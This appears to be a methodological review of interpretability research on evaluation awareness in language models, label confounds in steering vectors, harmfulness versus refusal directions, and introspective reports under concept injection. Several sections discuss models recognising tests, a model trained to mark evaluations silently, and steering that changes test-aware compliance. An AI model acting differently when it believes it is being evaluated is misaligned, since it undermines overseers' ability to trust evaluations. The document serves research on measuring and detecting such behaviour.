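One of the evaluation messages tells the model that supervisors are monitoring it in a trial. Combined with three different messages about ordinary use, it gave these scores for four Qwen2.5 models, with the correlation between score and the logarithm of model size:

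| Ordinary use | 0.5B | 1.5B | 3B | 7B | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent in the middle of a job | 0.170 | 0.176 | 0.189 | 0.217 | +0.94 |
| Model behind a busy application | 0.158 | 0.170 | 0.247 | 0.130 | −0.02 |
| Private everyday chat | 0.242 | 0.187 | 0.186 | 0.188 | −0.82 |

A researcher using only the first pair would conclude that larger models are more aware of being tested, while one using only the third would conclude the opposite. Of the 36 pairs, 21 gave a positive correlation and 15 a negative one. Correlations over four models can easily be noise, so Noël recalculated the trends on separate halves of the SAD prompts. The trends from the two halves correlated at 0.78, so each pair of messages produces a fairly stable trend in these models.

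Noël uses this to explain a disagreement between two papers. *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (Chaudhary, Su and colleagues, 2025) found that probe scores rise with model size across 15 models. *Representational Depth of Evaluation Awareness Shifts With Scale in Open-Weight Language Models* (Manek, 2026) found no steady trend in Qwen 2.5 and a decline in Gemma 2, from an AUROC of 0.756 at 2 billion parameters to 0.586 at 27 billion. Both results lie within the range of Noël's 36 correlations. The choice of prompts could produce such a disagreement, but it probably didn't here, because both studies built their directions as Nguyen and colleagues had, from 203 pairs with opposite answers, and they tested different models.

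### How similar the directions are

Noël also compared the directions by their cosine, which is 1 if two directions are the same and 0 if they are perpendicular. Two directions from the same pair of messages but separate halves of the tasks had a cosine of 0.9995. Directions from different pairs had an average cosine of 0.37, an angle of about 68 degrees.

The near-perfect agreement between halves shows only that the two messages have a consistent effect, which might include the effects of their tone, topic and vocabulary. The same two messages surround every task, and subtraction removes most of what the task contributes. Even a single task gave a direction with a cosine similarity of 0.99 to the one from all tasks.

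The second figure is well above zero, so the directions do have something in common. Noël attributes 27.3% of the variance in the directions to a part that all pairs share, 39.9% to the evaluation message and 31.5% to the message about ordinary use. The average of 0.37 includes pairs that share one of their messages. For directions that share neither, this breakdown implies a cosine of only about 0.27. The shared part could represent being tested, or it could reflect words about monitoring and grading, which appear in both kinds of message. (The private chat, for instance, comes with an assurance that nobody is grading it.)

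### Why more test prompts don't help

Noël used generalisability theory to find out how much the scores reflect differences between the models. Psychologists developed the theory for measurements that depend on the experimenter's choices, such as which questions to put in an exam. It divides the variance of the scores into parts due to the models, the framings, the test prompts and the interactions between them. Among the four Qwen2.5 models, differences between models accounted for 0.8% of the variance.

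Models are hard to compare mainly because the effect of framing differs from model to model. Suppose model A scores 0.20 and model B 0.10 with one framing, while a second framing reverses the scores. More test prompts would make all four scores more precise, but which model appears more aware would still depend on the framing. Averaging over many framings would reveal any general difference between the models.

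The reliability of a comparison between models is

reliability = V_m / (V_m + V_mf/k + V_mp/n + V_r/(kn))

V_m is the variance between models, V_mf the interaction between model and framing, V_mp the interaction between model and test prompts, and V_r the remaining variance. The researcher averages over k framings and n groups of test prompts. If V_m is set to 1, Noël's results imply that V_mf is about 45 and V_mp about 3.4. With one framing and unlimited test prompts, the reliability is 1 / (1 + 45), or about 0.02. With unlimited framings and the experiment's four groups of test prompts, it is 1 / (1 + 3.4/4), or about 0.54. Noël estimates that reaching 0.80, a usual standard, would take about nine framings if models differ as much as published scores suggest.

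The figure of 0.8% would also be low if the four models, which belong to one family, were about equally aware, so it doesn't mean that the probes detect almost nothing in them. Noël found shares of 3.2% in six Qwen3 models and 13.1% in four OLMo-2 models, so the exact figure depends on the models. In all three families, however, the interaction between model and framing was larger than the differences between models, which is good evidence against ranking models by a single framing.

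Asking models directly doesn't avoid the problem. *EvalDetectBench* (2026) reports that the best wording of the question differs between model families, and that a fixed set of questions can lower the AUROC by up to 0.08. Probe results also depend on technical details. Noël ran one published procedure in 12 ways that its description allows, for example with different treatments of line breaks, and this choice alone accounted for 27.5% of the variance.

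### Directions that contain no information about evaluation

A score needs a baseline, and here 0 is the wrong one. Noël took the questions with "yes" and "no" answers and gave each pair's difference a random sign:

d = (1/n) · Σ s_i (a_i − b_i)

Here a_i and b_i are the activations for the two answers to question i, and s_i is randomly +1 or −1. The random signs remove the consistent difference between the answers but leave the prompts, layers and scoring unchanged. In four Qwen2.5 models, these control directions reached 70 to 116% of Manek's published scores. For the 7B model, the published score was 0.190, while the control averaged 0.203 or 0.220, depending on how the prompts were formatted.

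Even an arbitrary direction tends to separate the two sets of SAD prompts somewhat. One reason is that the score comes from the best of dozens of layers, which favours lucky results. Another is that the sets differ in so many ways that they are very easy to tell apart. The test prompts are artificial multiple-choice questions, and the others are real requests. A classifier that only counted words separated them with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "would" for tests and "write" and "message" for requests.

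This is compatible with the AUROC of 0.517 for Nguyen and colleagues' random directions, because a random direction is as likely to score below 0.5 as above it, so an average over several would be close to 0.5 even if each one separated the prompts. Noël takes the absolute value, which prevents this cancellation. Nguyen and colleagues' own probe scored 0.816, which is still much further from 0.5 than the controls in the small Qwen models. Noël didn't run the control on Nguyen and colleagues' 70B model or on the 15 models of Chaudhary and colleagues. Correcting Chaudhary and colleagues' results only for the choice of the best layer lowered the correlation with size from 0.60 to 0.56, so the trend remains after that correction.

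### Matched pairs and steering

Heidari, Memarian and Rabusseau (2026) address the worry about format most directly in *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models*. They built directions from 16 pairs of prompts matched in style, length and topic. One prompt in a pair might begin "You are talking to a real user:" and the other "You are talking to an AI evaluator:". In the best layer of each of six models, the direction distinguished honesty-benchmark questions from real user requests with an AUROC above 0.7, and random directions didn't account for this.

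The matching makes it unlikely that format dominates the direction. However, Heidari and colleagues acknowledge that the prompts used for testing were not matched and differ in topic, style and length, so a direction with only a small style component could still separate them. They also checked whether models wrote more about being tested when a prompt's activations were more test-like. The correlation stayed below 0.19 in every model, and in four of the six its peak was lower than for random directions. But at least 93.9% of the responses contained no sign of evaluation awareness, so there was little variation to correlate with the activations.

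Steering had clearer effects. Pushing activations towards the evaluation side increased writing about evaluation, and the largest increase ranged from 0.2 to 1.5 points across models on a scale from 0 to 3. So the direction influences the output, but a direction built from the words "AI evaluator" might make a model write about evaluators without changing how it interprets its situation.

The same concern applies to *Linear Control of Test Awareness Reveals Differential Compliance in Reasoning Models* (Abdelnabi and Salem, 2025). Its paired harmful requests are nearly identical and differ mainly in whether a web address looks real or invented. Abdelnabi and Salem trained probes on passages from three models' reasoning, some of which suggested that the user might be testing the model. The probes were 93 to 95% accurate, which is unsurprising because they read the activations of the words that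 express the suspicion. The interventions are more informative. In QwQ-32B, changing the weights along the probe direction lowered the share of responses that mentioned a possible test from 17.7% to 0.8%, or raised it to 57.9%. The changes had similar effects on HarmBench, which was not part of the probe's training data.

Nayan and colleagues report that steering changed behaviour on three tasks, while random directions did not. They also report that probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 on rewritten prompts that made the models' own judgements worse than chance. The comparison with random directions shows that the effect depends on the direction used, but not whether the effective part of that direction represents a test or its format. Researchers could check this by steering with a direction for format alone, such as the difference in activations between Devbunova's rewritten requests and the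 originals.

### A model that marks tests

A flawed measurement is not evidence that the representation is absent. To check the measurement, researchers would need to know whether the model took each prompt for a test. Donnelly, Chapple and colleagues (2026) tried to create a label for this in *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness*. They trained Qwen3.5-27B to add § to its answer whenever it recognises an evaluation, and to stop writing about tests in its reasoning.

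The model added the sign to 99.7% of its answers to MMLU questions. When the system prompt said that the interaction was not an evaluation, the figure fell to 0.1%, although the questions and their format stayed the same. On HarmBench, saying that the interaction was an evaluation raised the figure from 5.0% to 94.3%. These results are much stronger evidence than a probe's AUROC that a model can represent being tested separately from format and use that information. However, they come from a single model trained to respond this way, and they concern tests that the prompt announces.

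Without such a statement, the sign mostly followed the format. It tended to appear on prompts that the original model had described as test questions, but not on those where it had suspected the user of testing it. Even telling the model that it was deployed left the figure for MMLU at 98.3%. (Developers can of course test a deployed model, so the statement doesn't exclude an evaluation.)

Donnelly and colleagues then tried to predict the sign from activations just before the model began to reason. Four directions from contrasting prompts had median AUROCs of 0.45 to 0.56 across four datasets, about as good as guessing. The best of their ten probes, built from passages of the original model's reasoning, reached 0.661. They fitted all the probes to the original model, so the additional training could have made the probes less accurate.

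That can't be the whole explanation, because one of the four directions, from the same earlier study as Heidari and colleagues' pairs, still worked for steering. Pushing activations along it raised the share of HarmBench answers with the sign from 5.0% to 40.8%, and pushing the other way lowered it to 0.2%. As with the learned directions for facts, an effect on the output doesn't show that the model's activations normally vary along that direction from one prompt to the next. A developer could use the direction to make the model act less as if it were being tested, but not to find out which prompts the model had recognised as tests.

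This direction seemed to predict the sign on one dataset, BIG-Bench Hard, with an AUROC of 0.931. But every prompt in that dataset began with either "Answer" or "Make", and the first word alone predicted the sign with an AUROC of 0.973.

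## Contradictions and refusals

If a model's successes nearly all share one label, a direction meant to represent its judgement may represent only that label.

### A model that never answers "contradiction"

In *Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models*, Yuan and Vlachos (2026) gave Llama-3.2-1B-Instruct pairs of statements, and the model had to label each pair "entailment" or "contradiction". It did almost perfectly on two rules: if Alice is a friend of Bob, Bob is a friend of Alice, and if Alice is taller than Bob and Bob is taller than Charlie, Alice is taller than Charlie. But it also answered that "Alice is married to Bob" entails "Alice is married to Alice", and that Alice must be next to Charlie if both are next to Bob. (The last example isn't strictly a contradiction, since three people at a small table can all be next to one another.)

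In a test of 16,384 pairs, the model got 99.7% of the 11,427 entailments right and none of the 4,957 contradictions. In a larger test, 12 of 18 models recognised fewer than 1% of the contradictions. Five of those 12 also got fewer than 10% of the entailments right.

Yuan and Vlachos tried to repair the small Llama model by adding a difference-of-means vector from layer 13 of 16. According to their appendix, they computed it from 100 contradictions the model had labelled correctly and 100 it had labelled wrongly. The correct labels came from few-shot prompts, which include worked examples. When they added the vector only to items from the two failing rules, accuracy on those items rose to 100%, and the other items were unaffected. However, a model that always answered "contradiction" would also get 100% on those items.

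### Why the difference points towards the label

A simple formula shows what such a vector contains. Suppose the activation just before the label is

h = m + c·r + y·u

Here y is +1 if the model is about to write "contradiction" and −1 if it is about to write "entailment", and u is the direction for this choice. The number c is 1 if the model has recognised the contradiction and 0 if it has not, r is the direction for that recognition, and m is everything else. When the right label is always "contradiction", every success has y = +1 and every failure has y = −1. The difference of means is then

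d = 2u + (c_s − c_f)·r + (m_s − m_f)

where c_s and c_f are the shares of successes and failures in which the model recognised the contradiction. The label contributes its full 2u in any case. Recognition contributes only if it was more common among the successes, and the last term includes the effect of the worked examples. (Yuan and Vlachos write the label part of the vector with the opposite sign, which would push the model towards "entailment".)

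Adding a multiple α of d to the residual stream near the end of the network changes the score for "contradiction" minus the score for "entailment" by roughly

α · d · (w_contradiction − w_entailment)

where the two w's are the vectors that the model uses to compute the labels' logits. This amount is the same for every prompt. If d lies mostly along the label direction, the intervention is therefore a constant bonus for one answer. Yuan and Vlachos didn't measure the angle between their vector and the difference of the two w's, so their case rests on how the model behaves.

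### Cross-rule transfer

Their main test, cross-rule transfer, applies the vector where the model doesn't need it:

1. Find rules that the model already applies with at least 95% accuracy.
2. Add the vector to every item from these rules.
3. Compare accuracy before and after, and count how many answers have changed to the label that the vector was meant to restore.
4. Classify the vector as a repair if accuracy stays at 95% or more, and as a label bias if accuracy falls and most of the errors use that label.

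The vector lowered the Llama model's accuracy on 500 entailments from 99.6% to 40.4%. All 298 errors were entailments that the model labelled as contradictions. A vector from principal component analysis, which finds the direction of greatest variation, lowered accuracy to 44.2%. In a similar test on ordinary sentences from an existing dataset, accuracy fell to 35.4%.

The vector didn't enable the model to distinguish contradictions from entailments. But the test can't show whether the vector represents the label or the judgement, because adding a direction that does represent the judgement "this is a contradiction" to every item would probably also make the model call entailments contradictions. Cross-rule transfer shows that an intervention is indiscriminate, but other evidence is needed to show what it changes.

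A label bias could also pass the test. Suppose the model prefers "entailment" by 2 logits on contradictions and by 3 on entailments. A bonus of 4 for "contradiction" reverses both preferences, but a bonus of 2.5 reverses only the one on contradictions and makes every answer right. The model would already distinguish contradictions from entailments, and the bonus would only move the threshold. Yuan and Vlachos write that no strength of their vector restored the contradictions without damaging the entailments. Yet their table lists 100% accuracy on the original benchmark for strengths of 0.25 to 1.0, all lower than the 1.5 they used in the test. If the 100% includes entailments, a weaker vector would have solved the task.

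### Label or judgement

Yuan and Vlachos also compared the vector with adding 3 to the logit of "contradiction". On three other reasoning benchmarks, the model originally answered "entailment" throughout and scored 50%, 71% and 54%. With either intervention, it answered "contradiction" throughout and scored 50%, 29% and 46%. Any intervention strong enough to force that answer would give the same scores, so the matching scores are weak evidence that the two interventions share a mechanism.

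In another control, Yuan and Vlachos labelled activations "success" or "failure" at random before computing the vector. The vector still made the model answer "contradiction", while random vectors of the same length had no effect. Shuffling should cancel the label part on average, but any one shuffle leaves a small imbalance. If the activations differ mainly along u, this imbalance also points along u, and rescaling the vector makes it strong again. Its sign would be random, so another shuffle could have pushed the model towards "entailment". They instead explain the result by saying that the successes were nearly all entailments and the failures nearly all contradictions. This conflicts with their appendix. The model also answers "entailment" to both, so such sets wouldn't differ in label.

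They also transferred the vector to Qwen-3.5-9B, using a linear map fitted to the two models' activations on the same texts. Accuracy rose from 6.2% to 96.6%, and a random map had no effect. The two models may share a direction for the label, but a shared direction for contradiction would explain the transfer equally well. Intervening at layer 2 of Llama instead of layer 13 raised accuracy by only 15.4 percentage points and made 3,465 right answers wrong. The effect may depend on being close to the output, although the same direction could also have a different meaning in layer 2.

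The most informative control varied when the vector was added. The model wrote out its reasoning before the label. Adding the vector only at the label had the full effect, while adding it only during the reasoning restored no contradictions. Steering also didn't improve the written reasoning. This is good evidence that the vector acts on the choice of label, at least in this model.

The test requires a model to label at least 95% of the 500 entailments correctly without steering, because a bias towards one label can look like an improvement when that label is correct. Qwen-3.5-9B got only 45.2% right without steering. Its own steering vector pushed it towards "entailment" and raised its accuracy to 74.2%. Since it missed the threshold, the main result comes from a single model with 1 billion parameters.

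### Recognising harm and refusing

Developers train chat models to refuse harmful requests, so researchers who compare harmful requests with harmless ones are mostly also comparing refusals with normal replies. But models sometimes accept a harmful request, and sometimes refuse a harmless one, such as "How do I strangle options to maximise my money?", because of its wording. Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025) used these exceptions to separate harmfulness from refusal in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*.

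Zhao and colleagues read activations at two tokens in three models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. One was the last token of the request. The other was the last token before the reply, after the fixed markers that chat software adds to every request. At each token, they calculated which of the two usual cases an exception resembled more:

score = cos(h, mean of refused harmful requests) − cos(h, mean of accepted harmless requests)

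| Exception | At the end of the request | Just before the reply |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful but accepted | closer to refused harmful requests | closer to accepted harmless requests |
| Harmless but refused | closer to accepted harmless requests | closer to refused harmful requests |

The activations grouped by harmfulness at the end of the request and by refusal just before the reply, though in Llama 2 the grouping by refusal appeared only in later layers. The four kinds of request came partly from different datasets, which could account for some of the grouping. But the harmless requests that the models refused often contained words like "kill", and a direction that only detected such words would have placed them with the harmful ones.

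Zhao and colleagues then built a direction for harmfulness and one for refusal. Both came mainly from harmful requests that the models had refused and harmless ones they had accepted, so only the token position where the activations were read separated the two factors. In Llama 2, the two directions had a cosine similarity of about 0.1, but they may differ partly because they come from different positions.

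Later studies disagree about how separate the harmfulness and refusal directions are, partly because they measure them in different ways. In *Tool Mediation Alters Refusal Mechanisms in Large Language Models*, Rodríguez, Garofalo and colleagues (2026) measured both directions at the token just before the reply. They compared harmful with harmless requests to find the harmfulness direction, and refused with accepted harmful requests to find the refusal direction. In the models where they could measure both, the cosine between the two reached 76 to 97% of its estimated ceiling. A contrast meant to find harmfulness at that token may therefore largely find refusal. Harmfulness and refusal are still distinct, because harmfulness remained decodable in two settings with different refusal rates.

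By contrast, *Decided Upstream, Written Late* (2026) reports that in a multilingual model, the activation change accompanying a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, with a cosine of at most 0.10. This change was much larger in the late layers, while the model detected harm around the middle layers. *HARC* (2026) finds that the harm and refusal directions are furthest apart in the late layers of Llama-3.1-8B.

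*Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) compared refusal with moral judgement at the same token. The two directions were clearly distinct in two models and less clearly so in a third. However, the judgement direction came from activations just before approving and disapproving answers, so it may partly represent a response.

### Balancing the labels

The simplest remedy for a label confound is to make each label equally common among successes and failures. The average y is then the same in both groups, so u cancels in the formula. This is nearly impossible with the small Llama model, because it got no contradictions right under the normal prompt and hardly any entailments wrong. Limiting every item to the same two possible answers, as in the experiments on redefined words, doesn't balance the labels.

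Even where the training set can be balanced, balancing removes only the label's average effect, not its interaction with the trait. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, built vectors for 40 datasets about traits such as sycophancy. They randomised whether A or B stood for the trait and, where relevant, whether "Yes" or "No" did. The vectors' effects still depended on these choices. One vector worked better when B was the answer that showed the trait, and another when A was. In several datasets, steering had the opposite of the intended effect on almost half the inputs.

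*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) finds that steering works better when the two sets of activations are well separated along the difference of means. Measuring this separation wouldn't reveal a label confound, since a label direction can separate the sets perfectly.

### Changing what the answers mean

A stronger remedy is to change which answer expresses which judgement. Brain researchers do this to separate decisions from movements. In *Abstract choice representations during stable choice-response associations*, Quinn, Sandhaeger and colleagues (2025) asked 16 people whether dots were moving mostly up or down. In some blocks of 96 trials, participants pressed the left button for up and the right for down, and in others they did the reverse. The researchers recorded the brain's magnetic fields and found information about the choice that neither the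 stimulus nor the button press explained. The patterns for choices and presses overlapped slightly. In *Abstract perceptual choice signals during action-linked decisions in the human brain*, the experimenters changed the mapping from trial to trial instead.

Zhao and colleagues similarly added a question to each request, which the model had to answer with "Certainly" if the request could cause harm and "No" otherwise. For a harmless request the right answer is "No", a word that can also begin a refusal. Adding the harmfulness direction changed the answer to "Certainly", while adding the refusal direction mostly left it at "No". If the harmfulness direction had only promoted refusal, it would have left the answer at "No" too.

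This is fairly strong evidence that the harmfulness direction affects the judgement, but the two interventions weren't fully matched. Zhao and colleagues added the harmfulness direction only to tokens before the question. They added the refusal direction to all tokens, because adding it only before the question had almost no effect. They also had to adapt the question to each model. They describe their work as an existence proof and don't claim that it covers every way models encode harmfulness and refusal.

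Jang, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Isolating a Language Model's Judgment with a Label-Free Subspace*, applied remapping more systematically. In their main task, a model has to say whether a proposed answer is correct. Let J be +1 if the model judges it correct and −1 if not, and let Y be +1 for the reply "Yes" and −1 for "No". The activation before the reply is then

h = m + J·j + Y·u

Normally Y = J, so the difference of means is 2j + 2u. If "No" means correct, Y = −J and the difference becomes 2j − 2u. Averaging the two leaves only 2j, the judgement. The formula also predicts what happens if researchers build a readout (a linear probe) with the normal instruction and use it with the reversed one. If j and u are perpendicular, the score is proportional to

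J · (|j|² − |u|²)

The readout carries no information about the judgement when the two parts are equally strong, and it indicates the opposite judgement when the label part is stronger.

Jang and colleagues didn't average the two differences. They subtracted the activations for the same input under different instructions, identified the few directions in which these differences were largest, and removed those directions from the readout. With the ordinary "Yes" or "No" question, the original readout had an AUROC of 0.815. Four other instructions gave these results, averaged over 14 combinations of model and dataset:

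| Instruction | Model's own answer | Original readout | Corrected readout |
|---|---|---|---|
| "No" means correct | 0.617 | 0.640 | 0.781 |
| "False" means correct | 0.593 | 0.665 | 0.787 |
| "0" means correct | 0.769 | 0.787 | 0.809 |
| Asks whether the answer is incorrect | 0.665 | 0.650 | 0.802 |

The effect was larger on other tasks. When Jang and colleagues negated the question, the original readout fell to 0.504 for entailment and 0.480 for the safety of a response, while the corrected readout reached 0.827 and 0.891. Replacing "Yes" and "No" with A and B made little difference, so the problem came mainly from the answer's meaning rather than its symbol. The original readout also failed most where the model followed the reversed instruction, as the formula predicts.

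The signal that remains after the correction may not all reflect judgement. A readout fitted at the end of the proposed answer, before the model received the question about correctness, already had an AUROC of 0.741. Part of the signal could therefore reflect how difficult the original question looked. Jang and colleagues also tested only two-way judgements with short replies, and they don't claim to have found the mechanism behind them.

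Researchers can also set the reply independently of the judgement. *No Reliable Evidence of Self-Reported Sentience in Small Large Language Models* (2026) adds copies of the training questions with an instruction to always answer "Yes" or always answer "No". A classifier trained on these copies can't succeed just by predicting the next word.

### Reading activations earlier

The label can't confound a measurement made before the model starts preparing the label. In Jang and colleagues' experiment, the original readout worked almost equally well halfway through the network under the ordinary, reversed and negated instructions, with AUROCs of 0.786, 0.781 and 0.783. At 90% of the way through, it reached 0.813 under the ordinary instruction but only 0.648 and 0.632 under the other two. Reading at the end of a request, as Zhao and colleagues did, applies the same idea to tokens instead of layers.

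But early activations also contain more about the prompt's wording. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers to detect malicious requests. Accuracy was at least 98% on the datasets used for training, but at most 43% on malicious requests from two other datasets. They also replaced the harmful content of malicious requests with harmless content, keeping the structure, for example by asking how to make bread instead of a weapon. The classifiers still labelled most of these harmless requests malicious. Accuracy recovered to between 83 and 100% when the researchers also changed the phrasing, so the classifiers had relied heavily on phrasing.

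Zhao and colleagues' measure of harmfulness has a similar weakness, perhaps because the contrast covered only some topics. On another dataset, their Qwen2 measure detected only 21.5% of harmful sexual texts. Adding 50 examples from that category to the harmful set raised this to 94.1%. Reading activations early can therefore remove the response from a contrast but leave differences in wording and topic, which testing on new kinds of prompt can reveal.

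## Reports of internal states

When someone asks a language model what it is thinking, it usually gives a fluent answer. Its training texts are full of people describing their thoughts, so it could produce that answer without using any information about its own activations. Researchers can check whether it uses such information by changing an activation and seeing whether the report changes. The report is then the behaviour under study, so they can't leave it out the way no-report experiments on people do.

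### Injecting a concept

In *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, Lindsey (2025) added vectors representing concepts to the activations of Anthropic's Claude models and asked the models whether they noticed anything. One vector was the difference between a model's activations on a text in capital letters and on a control prompt. With this vector added, Claude Opus 4.1 reported an injected thought that seemed related to loudness or shouting.

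For a more systematic test, Lindsey chose 50 random words and recorded the activation just before the model replied to "Tell me about" followed by the word:

v = activation for this word − mean activation for other words

Lindsey then told the model that a researcher might inject "thoughts" into its activations, and asked whether it detected one. Lindsey added v from just before this question until the end of the reply. A reply counted as a success only if it claimed a detection before naming the concept, and then named the concept correctly. The claim had to come first because the model could otherwise have inferred the injection from its own strange output.

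Opus 4.1 succeeded on about 20% of injection trials at the best strength and layer, which was about two thirds of the way through the network. When Lindsey injected nothing, it claimed no detections in 100 trials. The true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 3%, and choosing the best setting inflates the 20%, but these two facts don't explain the difference between the rates. The absence of false alarms seems to depend on later training. Base models, which have only learned to predict text, claimed injections so often on control trials that none had a positive score after Lindsey subtracted the false alarms.

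The model's ability to name the concept isn't surprising. The vector is taken just before the model talks about a word, so it includes processes that prepare the model to say that word. Lindsey makes a similar point and considers the initial "yes" the more interesting result.

Lindsey ran several controls to test other explanations for this "yes". Injecting the same vectors didn't make the model agree more often with unrelated questions that it normally answers with "no". The model might also have claimed a detection only to get a chance to mention the concept, so Lindsey told it to talk about a concept of its choice if it detected nothing. It still detected 18% of the injections.

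The model detected random vectors less readily. They had to be as long as a concept vector at strength 8, rather than the usual 2, and the model then detected 9 out of 100. At strength 4, it detected reversed concept vectors, which have no obvious meaning, about as well as the originals. Detection therefore doesn't seem to require a meaningful concept. Lindsey suggests that the model may have a mechanism that responds when activations deviate from what is normal in the context. Such a mechanism would need more than a fixed threshold, because what is normal depends on the prompt.

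In another experiment, Lindsey put an unsuitable word, such as "bread", into the model's reply and asked whether it had meant to say that. The model usually called the word an accident, but did so less often if Lindsey had injected the concept "bread" before the word appeared. Injecting it afterwards had no similar effect, so the concept's presence alone can't explain the change. Injection had the most effect at a layer just over halfway through the network, which suggests a different mechanism from the one that detects injected thoughts.

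### Injected concepts and odd prompts

Injection changes the model's activations but not the text, so the model can't infer the change from its input. Other tests of introspection lack this safeguard. In *Can LLMs Introspect?*, Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026) re-examined an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues in which a model sees labelled sentences, such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried", and has to label new ones. Each label depends on the model's own activations along some direction. A simple classifier that used only the tokens' initial vectors predicted one kind of label at least as well as the model did. For another kind, Singh and colleagues shuffled the moral labels used to find the direction, so that it no longer followed the sentences' meaning. The model's accuracy then fell almost to that of always choosing the more common label. The model could therefore have succeeded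 in the original experiment by classifying the sentences rather than its own activations.

Lindsey's experiment avoids this problem but has another confound. As Singh and colleagues point out, the statements "my activations were altered" and "my current state is unusual" are true on exactly the same trials. They separated the two with a third kind of trial, in which they left the activations alone but added text such as "You are obsessed with sushi". They used open models because researchers outside Anthropic can't access Claude's activations. If the models could answer only "injection" or "no injection", they claimed an injection on these percentages of trials:

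| Model | Nothing added | Injected vector | Odd prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 19.6 | 35.8 | 32.9 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.0 | 10.9 | 48.5 |
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.0 | 0.0 | 3.8 |

Gemma reported an injection far more often after an odd prompt than after a real injection. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern more clearly, but they also labelled many odd prompts as injections.

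Neither answer is quite right for an odd prompt, since the experimenters did manipulate the model, but not its activations. Singh and colleagues therefore added "prompt manipulation" as a third option. With one wording of the instructions, Llama-3.1-70B gave these answers, in per cent:

| What happened | "Nothing" | "Injection" | "Prompt manipulation" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1 | 11.7 | 22.3 |
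| Injected vector | 21.5 | 40.2 | 37.6 |
| Odd prompt | 55.0 | 17.3 | 27.7 |

After an injection, the model chose the two kinds of manipulation about equally often. Singh and colleagues conclude that a general sensitivity to irregularity would explain such reports. The table mostly fits this, because the model reported some manipulation on 78% of trials with an injection, 45% with an odd prompt and 34% with neither. When it reported a manipulation, it chose injection 52% of the time after a real injection and 38% after an odd prompt. This hints at a more specific sensitivity, but the rates varied so much between concepts that the difference may not mean much.

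Two features of the experiment limit what we can conclude from it about Claude. First, the odd prompts describe the manipulation explicitly, and Llama still missed it more than half the time, so it may simply have applied the instructions badly. Second, Singh and colleagues report that Llama-3.1-70B identified injections best when they were made at layer 2 of 80. Their vectors come from the word's own token, so adding one that early is almost like adding the word to the input, much as patching redefined words in the early layers was almost like replacing them. Confusing the injection with a prompt would then be a reasonable mistake. Lindsey's vectors came from just before the reply and worked best much later in the network.

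Lindsey and Singh and colleagues disagree less than the titles of their papers suggest. Lindsey had already proposed anomaly detection as an explanation, and Singh and colleagues don't conclude that models are incapable of introspection. Both say that introspection in the full sense requires the model to represent its own state as a state, and Lindsey acknowledges not having shown this directly. Singh and colleagues add that even a model that always distinguished injections from odd prompts might not meet this condition. A program that prints "my activations were altered" whenever an activation exceeds a certain size could detect injections reliably without representing anything about itself. Singh and colleagues suggest testing such an explanation with large unaltered activations and altered activations of normal size, which are the mixed conditions of a factorial design.

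### The Jacobian lens

Gurnee and colleagues (2026), in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, looked for the activations that a model can put into words. Their tool, the Jacobian lens, measures how a small change in the residual stream at one layer would affect the stream after the last layer, at the same token and all later ones. For a single prompt, a matrix of derivatives (a Jacobian) describes this effect. They average it over 1,000 prompts and all pairs of positions:

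J(ℓ) = average of ∂h_final(t′) / ∂h_ℓ(t), for t′ ≥ t

Multiplying this by the matrix that turns the final stream into logits gives one vector for every token in the vocabulary. The vector for "Spanish" is the direction in which a small change most increases, on average, the model's tendency to output "Spanish" now or later.

Averaging across prompts is meant to remove effects that depend on a particular context. If a push raises the score for "Spanish" by 3 on one prompt and lowers it by 3 on another, the effects cancel out. If it raises the score by 1 on nearly every prompt, the effect remains in the average. The lens therefore identifies what the model is generally disposed to say, even if it doesn't say it on this occasion.

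Gurnee and colleagues call the activations that can be built from a small number of these vectors, usually up to 25, the "J-space". In Claude Sonnet 4.5, the J-space part of an activation accounts for at most 10% of the variance. It has recognisable content from a little over a third of the way through the network. In the last few layers, the lens mostly shows the next word.

When the prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the lens shows "spider", which appears in neither the prompt nor the answer. Gurnee and colleagues then swapped the amounts of the "spider" and "ant" vectors in the model's activations, and the model's answer changed from 8 to 6. For example, an activation with 5 units of the "spider" vector and 1 of the "ant" vector would end up with 1 of "spider" and 5 of "ant", and would otherwise stay the same.

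The "spider" vector might already contain a little of the answer "8". But across 50 such questions, swapping the intermediate concepts took effect about 17% earlier in the network than swapping the answers, which suggests that the model uses the concept before it has computed the answer.

### How an injected concept gets into the report

Gurnee and colleagues used the lens to study a version of Lindsey's experiment. They started the model's reply with a claim to have detected a thought and let the model fill in the word. When they injected nothing, the model's most likely word was "elephant", and the lens already showed "elephant" at a comma in the user's message. The report thus seems to reflect something in the activations even without an injection.

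When the vector for "lightning" was injected into the user's message, the model named lightning at the right point in its reply but not before. To find out which part of a concept vector matters for these reports, the researchers split vectors like Lindsey's into a J-space part, with about 6 to 7% of the variance, and the remainder, then scaled both to the same length. The J-space part produced reports of the concept nearly as often as the lens's own vectors did, while the remainder produced few, even at several times the strength.

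They also identified the 1% of attention heads that best copy J-space content from one token to another. Setting these heads to zero lowered the rate of correct reports from 0.54 to 0.09, while removing an equal number of random heads from the same layers didn't lower it. This is quite specific evidence about how the concept reaches the reply. But the experimenters had supplied the claim of a detection themselves, so the results explain how the model names a concept, not how it notices one.

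### One passage, several tasks

Most of the comparisons in earlier sections changed the input and tried to keep the rest the same. Gurnee and colleagues did the opposite with a passage in Spanish. They kept the passage and changed what the model had to do with it. In each case, they exchanged "Spanish" and "French" in the activations at the tokens of the question:

| Task | Normal answer | After the swap |
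|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author in this language | García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give the word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the text | in Spanish | in Spanish |
| Say whether the language changes (after adding a French sentence) | Yes | Yes |

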